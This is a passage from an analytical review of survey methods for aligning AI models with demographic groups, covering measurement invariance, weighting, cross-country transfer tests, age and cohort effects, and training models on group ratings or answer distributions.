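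They then tested whether the statements worked the same way for people older and younger than 33. Forcing the two age groups to have equal loadings didn't make the model fit significantly worse (p = 0.36), nor did forcing equal intercepts (p = 0.82). Only the restriction on error variance failed (p = 0.00003), so by the usual standard a researcher could compare the two groups' averages. These results don't support the paper's claims that measurement invariance failed and that older people hold different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations.

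The failure suggests that the two groups' answers contained different amounts of noise or personal variation, which matters for anyone comparing how much each group agrees. But even this is uncertain, because 143 of the 170 raters were aged 18 to 33. At most 27 were older, and a test with so few older raters could easily miss a real difference in loadings or intercepts.

### Who takes part

Even a well-worded survey can mislead if its respondents don't represent the population. The ESS draws a random sample of everyone aged 15 and over who lives in a private household. Many studies of AI instead use online panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys for money. PRISM drew its English-speaking online workers from such a panel, as did Sang and Stanton for most of their raters. These samples may match the census on age and sex but still differ from the population in other ways, such as how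 comfortable people are with technology.

Researchers can correct some imbalances in a sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, as in poststratification. Wightman and colleagues used the ESS's weights to correct for differences in who agreed to take part. They did not weight countries by population, because the largest countries would then have dominated the results.

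Weighting corrects a sample only if the people who answer resemble those in the same category who don't. Suppose half of a country's people over 70 use the internet, and 60% of the users support a policy, compared with 30% of the non-users. Support in the age group is 45%, but an online panel would show 60%. Counting the panel's older members more heavily would leave that figure wrong and increase its influence on the national total. Leitgöb and colleagues give online surveys of income as an example, since poorer people's access to the internet varies between countries. They warn that weighting can leave such a bias in place or introduce one.

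Weights also reduce precision. If half of a sample of 100 people has a weight of 0.5 and the other half a weight of 1.5, the sample is only as informative as 80 people with equal weights. That loss is modest for a national estimate but serious for a profile with few members.

The choice of weights hardly mattered in Bratt's data, where countries' trust scores with and without weights had a correlation of at least 0.996. This suggests that weighting makes little difference to national averages from a carefully drawn sample, but it could matter more for small groups or in an online panel.

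People can also take part but skip questions, which can create a false consensus. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 hold the respectable view on a sensitive question, and half of the other 40 refuse to answer. The survey will record 60 answers against 20, so the majority will appear to be 75% instead of 60%. People who don't disclose their income also drop out of any profile that includes it. Wightman and colleagues found that income and occupation had more missing answers than most attributes.

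Surveys can define their populations differently. The ESS includes 15-year-olds and the WVS generally interviews adults, so "people under 25" are younger on average in the ESS. A difference between the two surveys might come from the extra teenagers rather than from a difference in values.

### Answers written by AI

People taking online surveys may also use language models to write their answers. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of participants they recruited through Prolific said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The models' answers were also more alike than people's. This affects studies that ask people to describe their values in their own words more than tick-box surveys, where asking a chatbot takes longer than answering.

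In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes whole surveys, including the tick boxes, without human help. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Its answers also stayed consistent with one demographic identity and with each other, so checking for contradictions wouldn't expose it either. The experiment shows that such fraud is possible, but doesn't measure how common it is.

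AI-written answers could distort consensus and separation in either direction. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes to a question, but a language model that always answers yes fills in 20% of the questionnaires in each group. The recorded shares become 68% and 52%, and F_ST falls from 0.04 to about 0.03, so the groups look more alike than they are. An agent that plays a demographic role, as Westwood's did, could have the opposite effect. If it gives stereotyped answers for a retired Catholic or a young liberal, the groups will look both more united and further apart than they are. Training a model on those answers would then teach it another model's assumptions about people.

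Face-to-face surveys are much less exposed to this, which is a good reason to keep using them despite their cost. Researchers who rely on online panels can interview a small random sample in person and compare the results. If members of a group agree with each other far more online than in person, the apparent consensus may come from who joined the panel, how they filled in the questionnaire or what software they used.

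## Testing whether demographic groupings hold in other countries and periods

Even a careful survey describes only the countries and years it covers, but a developer who trains a model on it will serve people in other countries and later years. The developer therefore depends on *transfer*, which means that a link between a demographic attribute and a value holds outside the country or period where researchers found it.

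### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call demographic groupings stable may mean that the same attributes matter most everywhere, so that religion, for example, outranks income in every country. They may mean that an attribute shifts answers in the same direction everywhere, so that graduates are always more liberal than non-graduates. Or they may mean that the same clusters of people appear everywhere, such as a cautious, traditional cluster and an adventurous, ambitious one.

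One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose graduates are 20 points more likely than other people to support a policy in one country and 20 points less likely in another. Education could be the best predictor in both, because measures such as F_ST ignore the direction of a difference, but a model trained on data from one country would predict the wrong direction in the other.

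The ranking of demographic variables by how much variance they explain can also differ between countries when the gaps between groups are the same. Suppose that in two countries, members of one religion score half a standard deviation higher on some value than everyone else. Religion explains about 6% of the variance in that value if members make up half of the population, but only about 1% if they make up 5%, so it could rank much lower in the second country.

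| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The same attributes matter most | Rank the attributes separately in each country and correlate the rankings |
| An attribute pushes answers the same way | Let its effect vary by country, or predict answers in a country left out of the analysis |
| The same clusters of people appear | Cluster each country separately and compare the results |

Attributes that matter about equally can change order by chance, so a ranking needs a margin of error. Researchers can estimate one with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new sample at random from the respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, then rank the attributes again. They repeat this thousands of times. All three tests also assume measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in each country. Without it, effects can't be compared between countries.

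### Letting an attribute's effect vary by country

A multilevel model can estimate an attribute's average effect and how much the effect differs between countries. For a person in country j,

y = α + aⱼ + (β + bⱼ)x + ε,

where y is the person's score on a value and x is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. The average score of non-graduates across countries is α, and aⱼ is how far country j departs from it. The average effect of a degree is β, and bⱼ is how far the effect in country j departs from that. The last term, ε, covers everything else about the person.

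The standard deviation of the bⱼ measures how much the effect varies across countries. If β is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, about 95% of countries will have an effect between 0.1 and 0.5, so the effect will have the same direction in nearly all countries, though its size will vary. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the effect will be reversed in about one country in six.

Wightman and colleagues cite two studies that seem to disagree about whether demographic groupings hold in other countries. Miles and Yeh (2022) found that the effects of demographic variables on personal values differ significantly between countries. Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020) found that culture makes little or no difference to the effects of age and gender.

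Miles and Yeh tested Schwartz's account, in which people adapt their values to their circumstances. In this account, age, gender and education matter because they shape those circumstances, so their effects should change when the circumstances do. Vilar and colleagues favour an explanation from lifespan psychology, in which people everywhere have to find a partner and a livelihood when young and cope with losses when old.

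Vilar and colleagues surveyed 21,362 people online in 20 countries, including Argentina, Indonesia, Japan and Ukraine. Participants rated the importance of 18 values from 1 to 7. Older people tended to care more about relationships and social rules, and less about excitement and success. Women rated relationships as more important than men did, and excitement and success as less important.

The researchers then checked whether a country's income, gender equality or individualism changed these effects. Only five of their 36 tests gave a 95% interval that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about two.

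That shows only that three national characteristics explain little of the variation between countries. The variation itself could still be large. Women's lead on relationship values averaged 0.19 points, with a standard deviation between countries of about 0.10, so it probably ranges from roughly zero to 0.4. For the effect of age on how much people value excitement, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, older people would value excitement less than younger people in about four-fifths of countries and more in the rest. When the researchers analysed each country separately, age differences were less consistent for excitement than for relationship values, though still in the expected direction.

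Their sample may also have made countries look more alike. People who complete a 35-minute online survey in Indonesia or the Philippines are probably more educated and urban than other people there, and so more like online respondents elsewhere. The researchers also left out the question about religion because it worked differently across countries, which removed a subject where the effect of age could plausibly vary a lot between countries.

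The two findings are compatible if effects usually have the same direction but differ in size. They also cover different attributes. Being 70 means fairly similar things in most countries, but having a degree can place someone in a small elite in one country and be as common as not having one in their age group in another. Developers therefore have better reason to expect an age or gender difference to hold in a new country than an education difference, though age and gender usually explain little of the variation in values.

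### Predicting a country left out of the analysis

In *leave-one-country-out* testing, researchers fit a model that predicts answers from demographic attributes using data from all countries but one, test it on the omitted country, and repeat this for each country. They compare the model's predictions with a baseline that always predicts the average answer. If the model is no more accurate than the baseline, the relationships it found between attributes and answers didn't transfer.

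Suppose a survey asks people in four countries whether they agree with a statement. In each country, half of the people are graduates and 60% of the people agree. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Country left out | Graduates who agree | Others who agree | Error using education | Error using only the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 6.7 | 10 |
| B | 75% | 45% | 13.3 | 15 |
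| C | 65% | 55% | 0 | 5 |
| D | 50% | 70% | 20 | 10 |
| Average | | | 10 | 10 |

When country D is left out, graduates in the other three countries average 70% and everyone else averages 50%. Using those figures to predict D's results gives an error of 20 points for both groups, because in D graduates are at 50% and everyone else is at 70%. Guessing 60% for everyone gives an error of 10 points. Using education improves the prediction in three of the four countries, but the average improvement across all four is zero, so researchers should report each country's result as well as the average.

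Real countries also differ in their overall level of agreement. If 30% of graduates and 10% of others agreed in a fifth country, a model fitted to A, B and C would predict the 20-point gap correctly but miss both figures by 40 points. A developer can test whether the gap holds in the new country, even if the level does not, by comparing the model with a baseline that uses that country's own average. If the gap holds, the developer may need only a small local survey to correct the level.

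The choice of baseline can change the conclusion of a transfer test. *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (2026) reports such a test in five countries, though not on values. It uses the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUCs in the left-out countries ranged from 0.62 in Pakistan to 0.87 in Afghanistan and were on average within 0.01 of those from models fitted inside each country. But a simpler baseline, based on each country's survey design, did slightly better on average, so despite this close match, the detailed profiles added nothing that reliably carried over.

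*Conditional Values* (2026) applies the test to attitudes towards AI. The average AUC in a left-out country was 0.654, clearly better than guessing, but individual countries ranged from 0.482 to 0.747. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were all below 0.55, so a developer who relied on the average would have had almost no useful information about people in those four countries.

Leaving out one country is also a fairly easy test if similar countries remain in the data. A model trained on data from Sweden and Denmark can predict answers in Norway well. Zhu and colleagues tested DVMap on eight countries outside its training data, but half of them share a broad cultural background with countries in it. Leaving out a whole region would be a harder test, and closer to what a developer faces when entering a market that has no good survey.

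### Country and demographics in the European Social Survey

Wightman and colleagues compared country with demographics as predictors of how close a person's answers were to those of ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used data on 50,116 people from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, carried out in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. They considered 15 attributes, including education, occupation, income, religion, migration background, political interest and time spent online.

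The study started with 47 questions on values and opinions, three of which had three versions each, and dropped eight items that at least one model refused every time. Average closeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 depending on the model.

The models' answers were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. People who were comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to manage. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the widest gap for any attribute, while women scored only about 0.01 higher than men. Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, a larger gap than any between demographic groups. A gap of 0.09 is about one step per question on an 11-point scale, or less than half a step on a five-point one.

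#### How much country explains

Wightman and colleagues predicted each person's score from country alone, from the 15 attributes alone, and from both. They fitted each equation to nine-tenths of the respondents and tested it on the rest. Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variance (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). For every model, country explained about as much as all 15 attributes together, or more. The equations that used both performed best, explaining between 27.8% and 42.8%, so country and demographics each explained some variance that the other did not.

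Wightman and colleagues also compared simple equations, which add up the effects of the attributes, with *gradient-boosted trees*, which can capture effects that vary by country or depend on another attribute. The trees did little better than the equations for every language model except Mistral Large. The researchers infer that the demographic patterns are largely the same across Europe.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because effects can vary a lot even when accounting for that variation explains little additional variance. If an attribute divides people into two equal halves whose scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations on average, it explains about 2% of the variance. If that gap varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.15, it will be close to zero in some countries and 0.6 in others, but letting the gap differ by country would explain only about another 0.6%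 of the variance.

The analysis also doesn't test whether the equations transfer to a new country. The people held back for testing came from the same 30 countries as everyone else, so the equations had been fitted to data from at least several hundred of their compatriots. Leaving out each country in turn would be simple to add, since the data and code already exist.

#### Reweighting countries to have the same population

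Countries might differ only because different kinds of people live in them. If graduates score higher on a value everywhere and make up a larger share of the population in Sweden than in Bulgaria, Sweden's average will be higher even if Swedish and Bulgarian graduates score the same.

Researchers can use *inverse propensity weighting* to check whether demographic groupings hold across countries. For each person, they estimate the probability that someone with the same attributes lives in that person's country, then weight the person by one divided by that probability. People whose attributes are rare in their country but common elsewhere therefore count for more.

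Suppose 20% of a country's people are graduates, compared with 40% across Europe. Graduates there average 0.70 and everyone else averages 0.60, so the country averages 0.62. Reweighting to match the European share gives each graduate a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 0.75, which raises the average to 0.64. If the European average is also 0.64, the country's whole shortfall came from having fewer graduates.

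In Wightman and colleagues' study, differences in the 15 attributes explained very little of the gap between countries. Reweighting reduced the standard deviation of the country averages by between 1% and 15%, depending on the model. For six of the ten models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

The method works only if each kind of person lives in every country, which is doubtful for religion. Sweden has few Orthodox Christians to weight more heavily, and Greece has few Protestants. Wightman and colleagues capped the weights by treating any probability below 1% as 1%, which affected 4.6% of respondents. The countries still differed noticeably in religious denomination after reweighting, and denomination had the widest gap in scores, so some of the remaining country differences could be religious. Israel's average depended on how the researchers handled the low probabilities,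 but the broad order of the countries did not.

#### What closeness to a model reveals about people

These results measure how far people's answers are from a language model's, which reflects their values only indirectly. If the model chooses 3 on a five-point question, someone who answers 1 and someone who answers 5 both score 0.6, though they hold opposite views. Two countries could therefore have the same average score and disagree on every question.

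The share of variance explained by country also depends heavily on the chatbot. It was nearly four times as large for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Mistral Large, even though the people and their answers were the same. The share therefore does not measure how much values differ between countries, since that would not change with the chatbot. When Vilar and colleagues measured values directly, country accounted for 6% to 11% of the variance in each of their six value scores.

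Averaging dozens of questions into one score also raises the figure, because it cancels much of the noise in individual answers. The range of 7.3 to 27.8% therefore doesn't contradict the F_ST of 7.4% that Desmet and colleagues found for individual questions.

The scores also partly reflect how people use scales. A model that always picks the middle option will be closer to people who avoid extremes, whatever those people believe. Wightman and colleagues calculated scores for a hypothetical model like this and found that it didn't reproduce their main patterns, though it could account for some of the differences between groups.

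#### Why the value questions give a different result

When Wightman and colleagues use only the 21 items from Schwartz's questionnaire, country explains much less of the variance for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and compared with demographics. Claude Opus 4.6 is the only model for which country still explains far more of the variance than demographics.

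The likely reason is that the questions cover different subjects. Schwartz's items concern broad aims, such as being rich, helping people nearby or following tradition. The other questions include whether gay couples should be able to adopt, whether European unification has gone too far, and how much people trust the European Parliament. National politics and media directly shape opinions on these subjects, so people in different countries can disagree about them while sharing the same broad priorities. Fischer and Schwartz found that people in different countries largely do share these priorities.

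Whether country or demographics matters more therefore depends on what counts as a value. Country is worth knowing when a chatbot is asked about immigration or adoption law, but it's probably less useful than the literature on cultural alignment suggests when someone wants help weighing ambition against family.

### Whether the same clusters appear

Researchers can sort people by their answers instead of by demographic group, then check whether the same clusters appear elsewhere. To compare two ways of sorting the same people, they often use the *adjusted Rand index*, which is based on how many pairs of people both sortings put together, corrected for chance. The index is 1 when the sortings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

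Suppose one sorting divides six people into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another moves person 3 to give {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 possible pairs of people, 6 are together in the first sorting, 7 are together in the second, and 4 are together in both. The number expected in both by chance is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8. The adjusted Rand index takes the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5, as the maximum. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, even though only one person moved.

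Researchers can bootstrap the data, repeating the clustering on resamples to check whether the same people still cluster together. This shows whether the clusters depend on a few respondents, but not whether they hold in other populations, because every resample comes from the same one. To test that, researchers can cluster people in one country, assign people in a second country to those clusters, and then cluster the second country from scratch. An agreement index measures how closely the two groupings of the second country's people match.

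Even the number of clusters can be uncertain. *Conditional Values* compares solutions with 10, 11, 12 and 13 clusters, and the average adjusted Rand index is between 0.64 and 0.66 for all four. These scores are well above the 0 expected by chance, but they are too similar to justify choosing one number of clusters over another based on stability.

The best evidence that value clusters last comes from Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*. They applied latent class analysis to the Schwartz items in three rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2008, 2010 and 2012, with 155,467 respondents in 32 countries. Analysing each round separately, they settled on five classes every time:

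- Growth (15–16% of people), who care about openness and other people's welfare and relatively little about security or status
- Strong Social Focus (17–19%) and Weak Social Focus (26–29%), who put tradition, security and other people ahead of personal ambition
- Strong Personal Focus (15–18%) and Weak Personal Focus (22–24%), who lean towards success, wealth and enjoyment

The answers typical of each class were nearly the same from round to round, with correlations between 0.976 and 0.997. Each class's share within a country changed by only 4 percentage points on average. A strict test still rejected the hypothesis that the classes were identical in all three rounds, and it also rejected a looser version in which only some answers had to match. Rudnev and colleagues accepted the looser version because such tests are oversensitive in large samples.

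About a third of people in Western Europe belonged to the Growth class, compared with 6 or 7% in post-communist countries. But most countries contained all five classes, so you can't reliably predict a person's class from their country.

This is good evidence of stability over four years, but it doesn't show that the same classes would appear if each country were analysed separately. Rudnev and colleagues pooled the countries because they wanted a typology for Europe as a whole, just as Taras and colleagues pooled theirs to find between four and eight classes. A pooled analysis assigns every Bulgarian to a European class, even if Bulgarians analysed alone would form different classes.

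The number of classes has also varied between analyses by the same team. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt found six classes in 33 countries in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2013), and five in 29 countries in *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2016). In the 2014 analysis, two common measures of fit kept improving as the researchers added classes, and they used a third test to choose five. The classes are therefore better understood as a useful summary of European values than as natural kinds of people.

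### Age, generation and the year of the survey

Age groups pose a special difficulty because their members change. In ten years, the group aged 60 to 69 will consist of people who are now in their fifties.

Suppose that in 2026, 60-year-olds average 4.6 on the importance of tradition and 30-year-olds average 4.0. People may become more traditional as they get older, which is an *age effect*. Or people born in 1966 may always have been more traditional than people born in 1996, which is a *cohort effect*. Both explanations fit the 2026 survey equally well, but they predict different answers from the 30-year-olds when they reach 60.

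| Explanation | 30-year-olds in 2036 | 40-year-olds in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Age effect | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Cohort effect, if the trend continues | 3.8 | 4.0 |

There may also be a *period effect*, when something such as a war or a recession changes everybody's answers at once. Repeating the survey doesn't fully separate the three, because the survey year always equals a person's birth year plus their age. Suppose that

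score = a × age + c × birth year + p × survey year,

leaving out a constant. Adding 0.01 to a and to c while subtracting 0.01 from p changes none of the predicted scores. The data therefore can't show which set of trends is correct, however many people researchers interview.

Researchers have to add an assumption, such as no long-term period trend, and their answer depends on it. This problem applies only to steady trends, so the data can still show a sudden change in one year or a generation that differs from those before and after it.

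Following the same people over time helps but doesn't remove the problem, because people age exactly as fast as the years pass. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found clear differences between generations. VU Amsterdam, Leijen's university, reports that Millennials, born between 1980 and 1992, revised their values faster than older generations. But the Millennials were in their teens and twenties when the study began (the youngest participants were 16), so they may have changed faster because they were young rather than because of when they were born.

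Researchers disagree about whether age differences in values come mainly from generation or from stage of life. Researchers on the European Values Study believe that most people keep much the same values throughout their lives and that the greatest changes occur between generations, according to Univers' article *Atlas of European Values*. Vilar and colleagues instead attribute age differences mainly to stage of life. They argue that because Indonesia, Brazil and New Zealand had such different histories in the twentieth century, generational effects should have produced different age patterns in each country, but the patterns were similar.

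The countries' similar histories weaken that argument. In most of them, younger generations grew up with more schooling, more money and more access to foreign media than their parents did. If those changes made people care more about excitement and less about tradition, generations would differ in the same direction almost everywhere, and a single survey would show the age pattern that Vilar and colleagues found.

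Larger samples don't settle the question either. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a large recent study that has the same limitation because it compared people of different ages at one time.

Whether values follow age, birth year or events affects how a developer should label survey results. If they follow age, a model can keep using "people in their sixties". If they follow birth year, it should use "people born in the 1960s". If they follow events, neither label will stay accurate without new data. Age has become a weaker predictor of values in the General Social Survey since the 1970s, so the ranking of attributes by predictive strength can also change.

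Country labels can also go out of date. In survey data from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022, values of tolerance and self-expression diverged sharply between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. A model trained on the early surveys would have underestimated later differences between regions.

Developers can test whether groupings hold over time without settling why values change. For example, they can fit a model to the European Social Survey's rounds up to 2014 and predict the answers from 2023 and 2024. The baseline should be each country's average answer in its last round up to 2014. If the model doesn't predict better than that, nothing it learned about demographic groups still held ten years later.

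## Using group agreement as a training target

A model trained on reliable survey answers from groups whose views stay consistent in new countries and later years might still not answer as those groups do. Even if it did, its developer would need a reason to think a chatbot should act on what a group agrees about.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black people. They recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic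 person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

The paper's abstract reports that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, which sounds larger than the same difference expressed in percentage points. The table converts each significant result to percentage points, assuming that half of the comparison group agrees that an answer has the quality being rated.

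| Group and comparison | Quality | Odds ratio | Share of the group that would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black people, compared with white people | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
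| Black people, compared with white people | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven results come from 70 coefficients, and chance alone would make three or four of those significant. Only three clearly pass a Bonferroni correction: men on stereotyping, Black people on sensitivity and people in their fifties on helpfulness. People over 60 didn't differ significantly from young people on helpfulness, which is odd if age caused the difference among people in their fifties. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

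People within each group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, which Ali and colleagues describe as substantial variation within groups rather than consensus.

They then fine-tuned seven small language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on an equal number of ratings from each group in a pair. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black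 people's.

Ali and colleagues found that differences between groups of raters carried over consistently to all seven models. But the models all learned from the same raters. If the women in this sample happened to be unusually strict, every model would have learned that strictness, so agreement among the models doesn't show that the differences would hold in a second sample of people.

The emotional awareness scores are also hard to interpret. Conservatives and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the same answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to how white liberals judge emotional awareness. A better test would have members of each group rate the model trained on their own group's ratings.

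### What to do with disagreement

At least two people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of turning these ratings into training data.

| Ratings kept for each answer | Change in the models' toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average | −0.229 |
| The most common one | −0.158 |
| One rater's, chosen at random | −0.146 |
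| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings. The difference between keeping every rating and majority voting (0.084) is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. How developers handle disagreement may therefore matter more than whose ratings they collect.

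The poor result for unanimous ratings doesn't show that consensus is bad training data, because the unanimous set was so small. Only about 260 of the 1,761 answers had unanimous ratings, whereas keeping every rating gave 5,475 to train on. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of examples.

Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare, since both give one rating per answer. Averaging did much better, probably because there were so few raters. With about three raters and five options, there is often no single most common rating, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Majority voting therefore often meant picking one person's rating, while averaging used everyone's. This is why majority voting did hardly better than deliberately picking one person's rating.

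The experiment also treats lower toxicity as success. That is reasonable for a model that began without safety filtering, but toxicity doesn't measure how closely the model follows its raters.

### Whether models exaggerate or flatten group differences

Many developers skip training and describe a person in the prompt. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this approach in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models the demographics of real respondents to the General Social Survey (GSS) and the World Values Survey (WVS), and asked each model to predict those respondents' answers.

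The simple form of the ICC measures how much of the variation in answers lies between groups. One GSS statement is that everyone is better off if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after the family. By this measure, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers to it, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24% across seven political categories.

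These are extreme cases. In the GSS data, the median excess over the human figure was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Part of that excess may be chance, because Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full survey but the models' figures from about 100 simulated respondents per question. With 100 respondents and seven political categories, even random answers would put about 6% of the variation between groups. The researchers resampled the same respondents to get confidence intervals, which doesn't remove this bias. But the bias is too small to explain a figure of 60%, so the exaggeration on politically charged questions is real.

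The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smaller ones. The models also did not predict individuals well. The best one got 28% of the WVS answers right, while a table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics got 39%.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that models flatten the differences between groups. They defined groups by up to four attributes and looked for the pairs of groups that disagreed most in three datasets, on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. They asked models to answer as members of those groups, and correlated the distance between each pair's human answers with the distance between the model's answers for that pair. The correlations were weak or negative. The highest was 0.30, on political opinions,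 and GPT-4o's on websites was −0.37.

A correlation shows whether a model puts the larger differences between the right pairs of groups, but not whether the differences are the right size. If three pairs of groups are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 apart among real people, a model that puts them 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 apart still has a correlation of 1.

| Distances in the model's answers | Correlation with people | Size of the differences |
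|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | +1 | Half the real size |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | +1 | Twice the real size |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | −1 | Larger than in reality for every pair |

A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out exaggeration. It is also more likely when every pair in the sample disagrees strongly, because the human distances then cover a narrow range. Some of those distances may be large only because the groups were defined so narrowly that few people belonged to them.

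Bhattacharyya and colleagues have more direct evidence of flattening inside the models. They gave a model descriptions of people to answer as, averaged its internal activations for each person, and measured how far apart these averages were. For one version of Qwen, the mean distance fell from 14.38 when the descriptions gave only age and gender to 5.90 when they were most detailed. The effect was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the base models. But these distances don't measure how much the answers differ, since a small change in activations could still produce a different answer.

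Both studies found that models get the pattern of differences wrong. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of comparisons on the GSS and 72% on the WVS. A model may produce a caricature when prompted with one strong political label, and may miss what distinguishes the person when given a long description. Running both measures on the same questions and groups would test this.

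Both studies tested prompts. Training on survey data might correct the errors, but early results are not encouraging. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on surveys erases variation between cultures. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which fine-tunes models on Wave 7 of the WVS, describes a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving diversity.

### Training on the most common answer

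Part of the problem may come from what developers reward. Suppose 80% of a group would say yes to a question and 20% would say no. If the developer trains the model to give the group's most common answer, the model always says yes. Its answers have zero entropy, compared with 0.72 bits for the group's, and make the group look unanimous when a substantial minority disagrees.

Keeping every member's own answer in the training data doesn't necessarily help. If the model says yes with probability q and gets a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen member, its expected reward is

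0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

This is highest when q is 1, so the model still learns to say yes every time. If the developer instead scores the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the member's answer, the expected score is

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q is 0.8. The same data therefore produce a unanimous group or an accurate one, depending on the scoring rule. Accuracy as a test has the same defect. A model that always says yes matches 80% of members, but one that says yes 80% of the time matches only 68%.

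Training on the most common answer can also erase or exaggerate the differences between groups.

| Share saying yes in two equal groups | F_ST among people | Model's answers | F_ST in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 0.05 | Yes for both | None, because nobody disagrees |
| 55% and 45% | 0.01 | Yes for one, no for the other | 1 |

The groups that differ more become identical, while those that barely differ become opposites. This may be one reason some researchers see flattening and others see caricature. There is at least one other reason, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when they asked models for the probability of each answer.

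### Matching the whole distribution

The alternative is to aim for the full spread of answers. This matters for most survey questions, according to *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In 56.8% of the 28,763 combinations of country and question it examined, no answer had more than 60% support.

Their method estimates a country's distribution of answers without training on survey results. A language model selects the attributes relevant to the question, always including age and gender and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. The method then forms every combination of these attributes, estimates its share of the population from public statistics, and removes combinations that seem implausible. For each remaining group, a model writes several perspectives that its members might hold. Another model estimates how likely someone with each perspective is to choose each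 answer. The method averages these estimates to get each group's distribution, then averages across groups to get the country's.

Wu and colleagues measured error with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the estimated and real distributions are identical. With one version of Qwen, the error was 0.39 when the prompt named only the country and 0.27 with their method. An earlier method, which combines models trained on texts from different communities, had an error of 0.36. Fine-tuning on real survey distributions did better with one of four models but worse with the other three.

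Much of the improvement came from allowing disagreement within groups. The average error for individual groups was 0.38 when the method wrote one perspective per group and 0.27 when it wrote several. Both versions used the same demographic labels, so the labels don't explain the difference.

Giving every group equal weight produced slightly better national estimates than weighting groups by their share of the population. Population weights should work best if each group's estimate is correct, but Wu and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, and equal weights reduced the influence of those errors. A good national estimate can therefore include poor estimates for individual groups. The population shares are also rough, because the method multiplies the share of each attribute as if attributes such as religion and education were unrelated.

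A correct distribution also doesn't determine what a chatbot should tell one person. If 80% of a user's group say yes, a model that samples from the distribution will answer yes to four users in five and no to the fifth, at random. It could instead explain that most of the group say yes and a sizeable minority say no. That is a good answer to a question about public opinion, but less useful to someone who wants help deciding what to do.

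### Models that have already seen the survey

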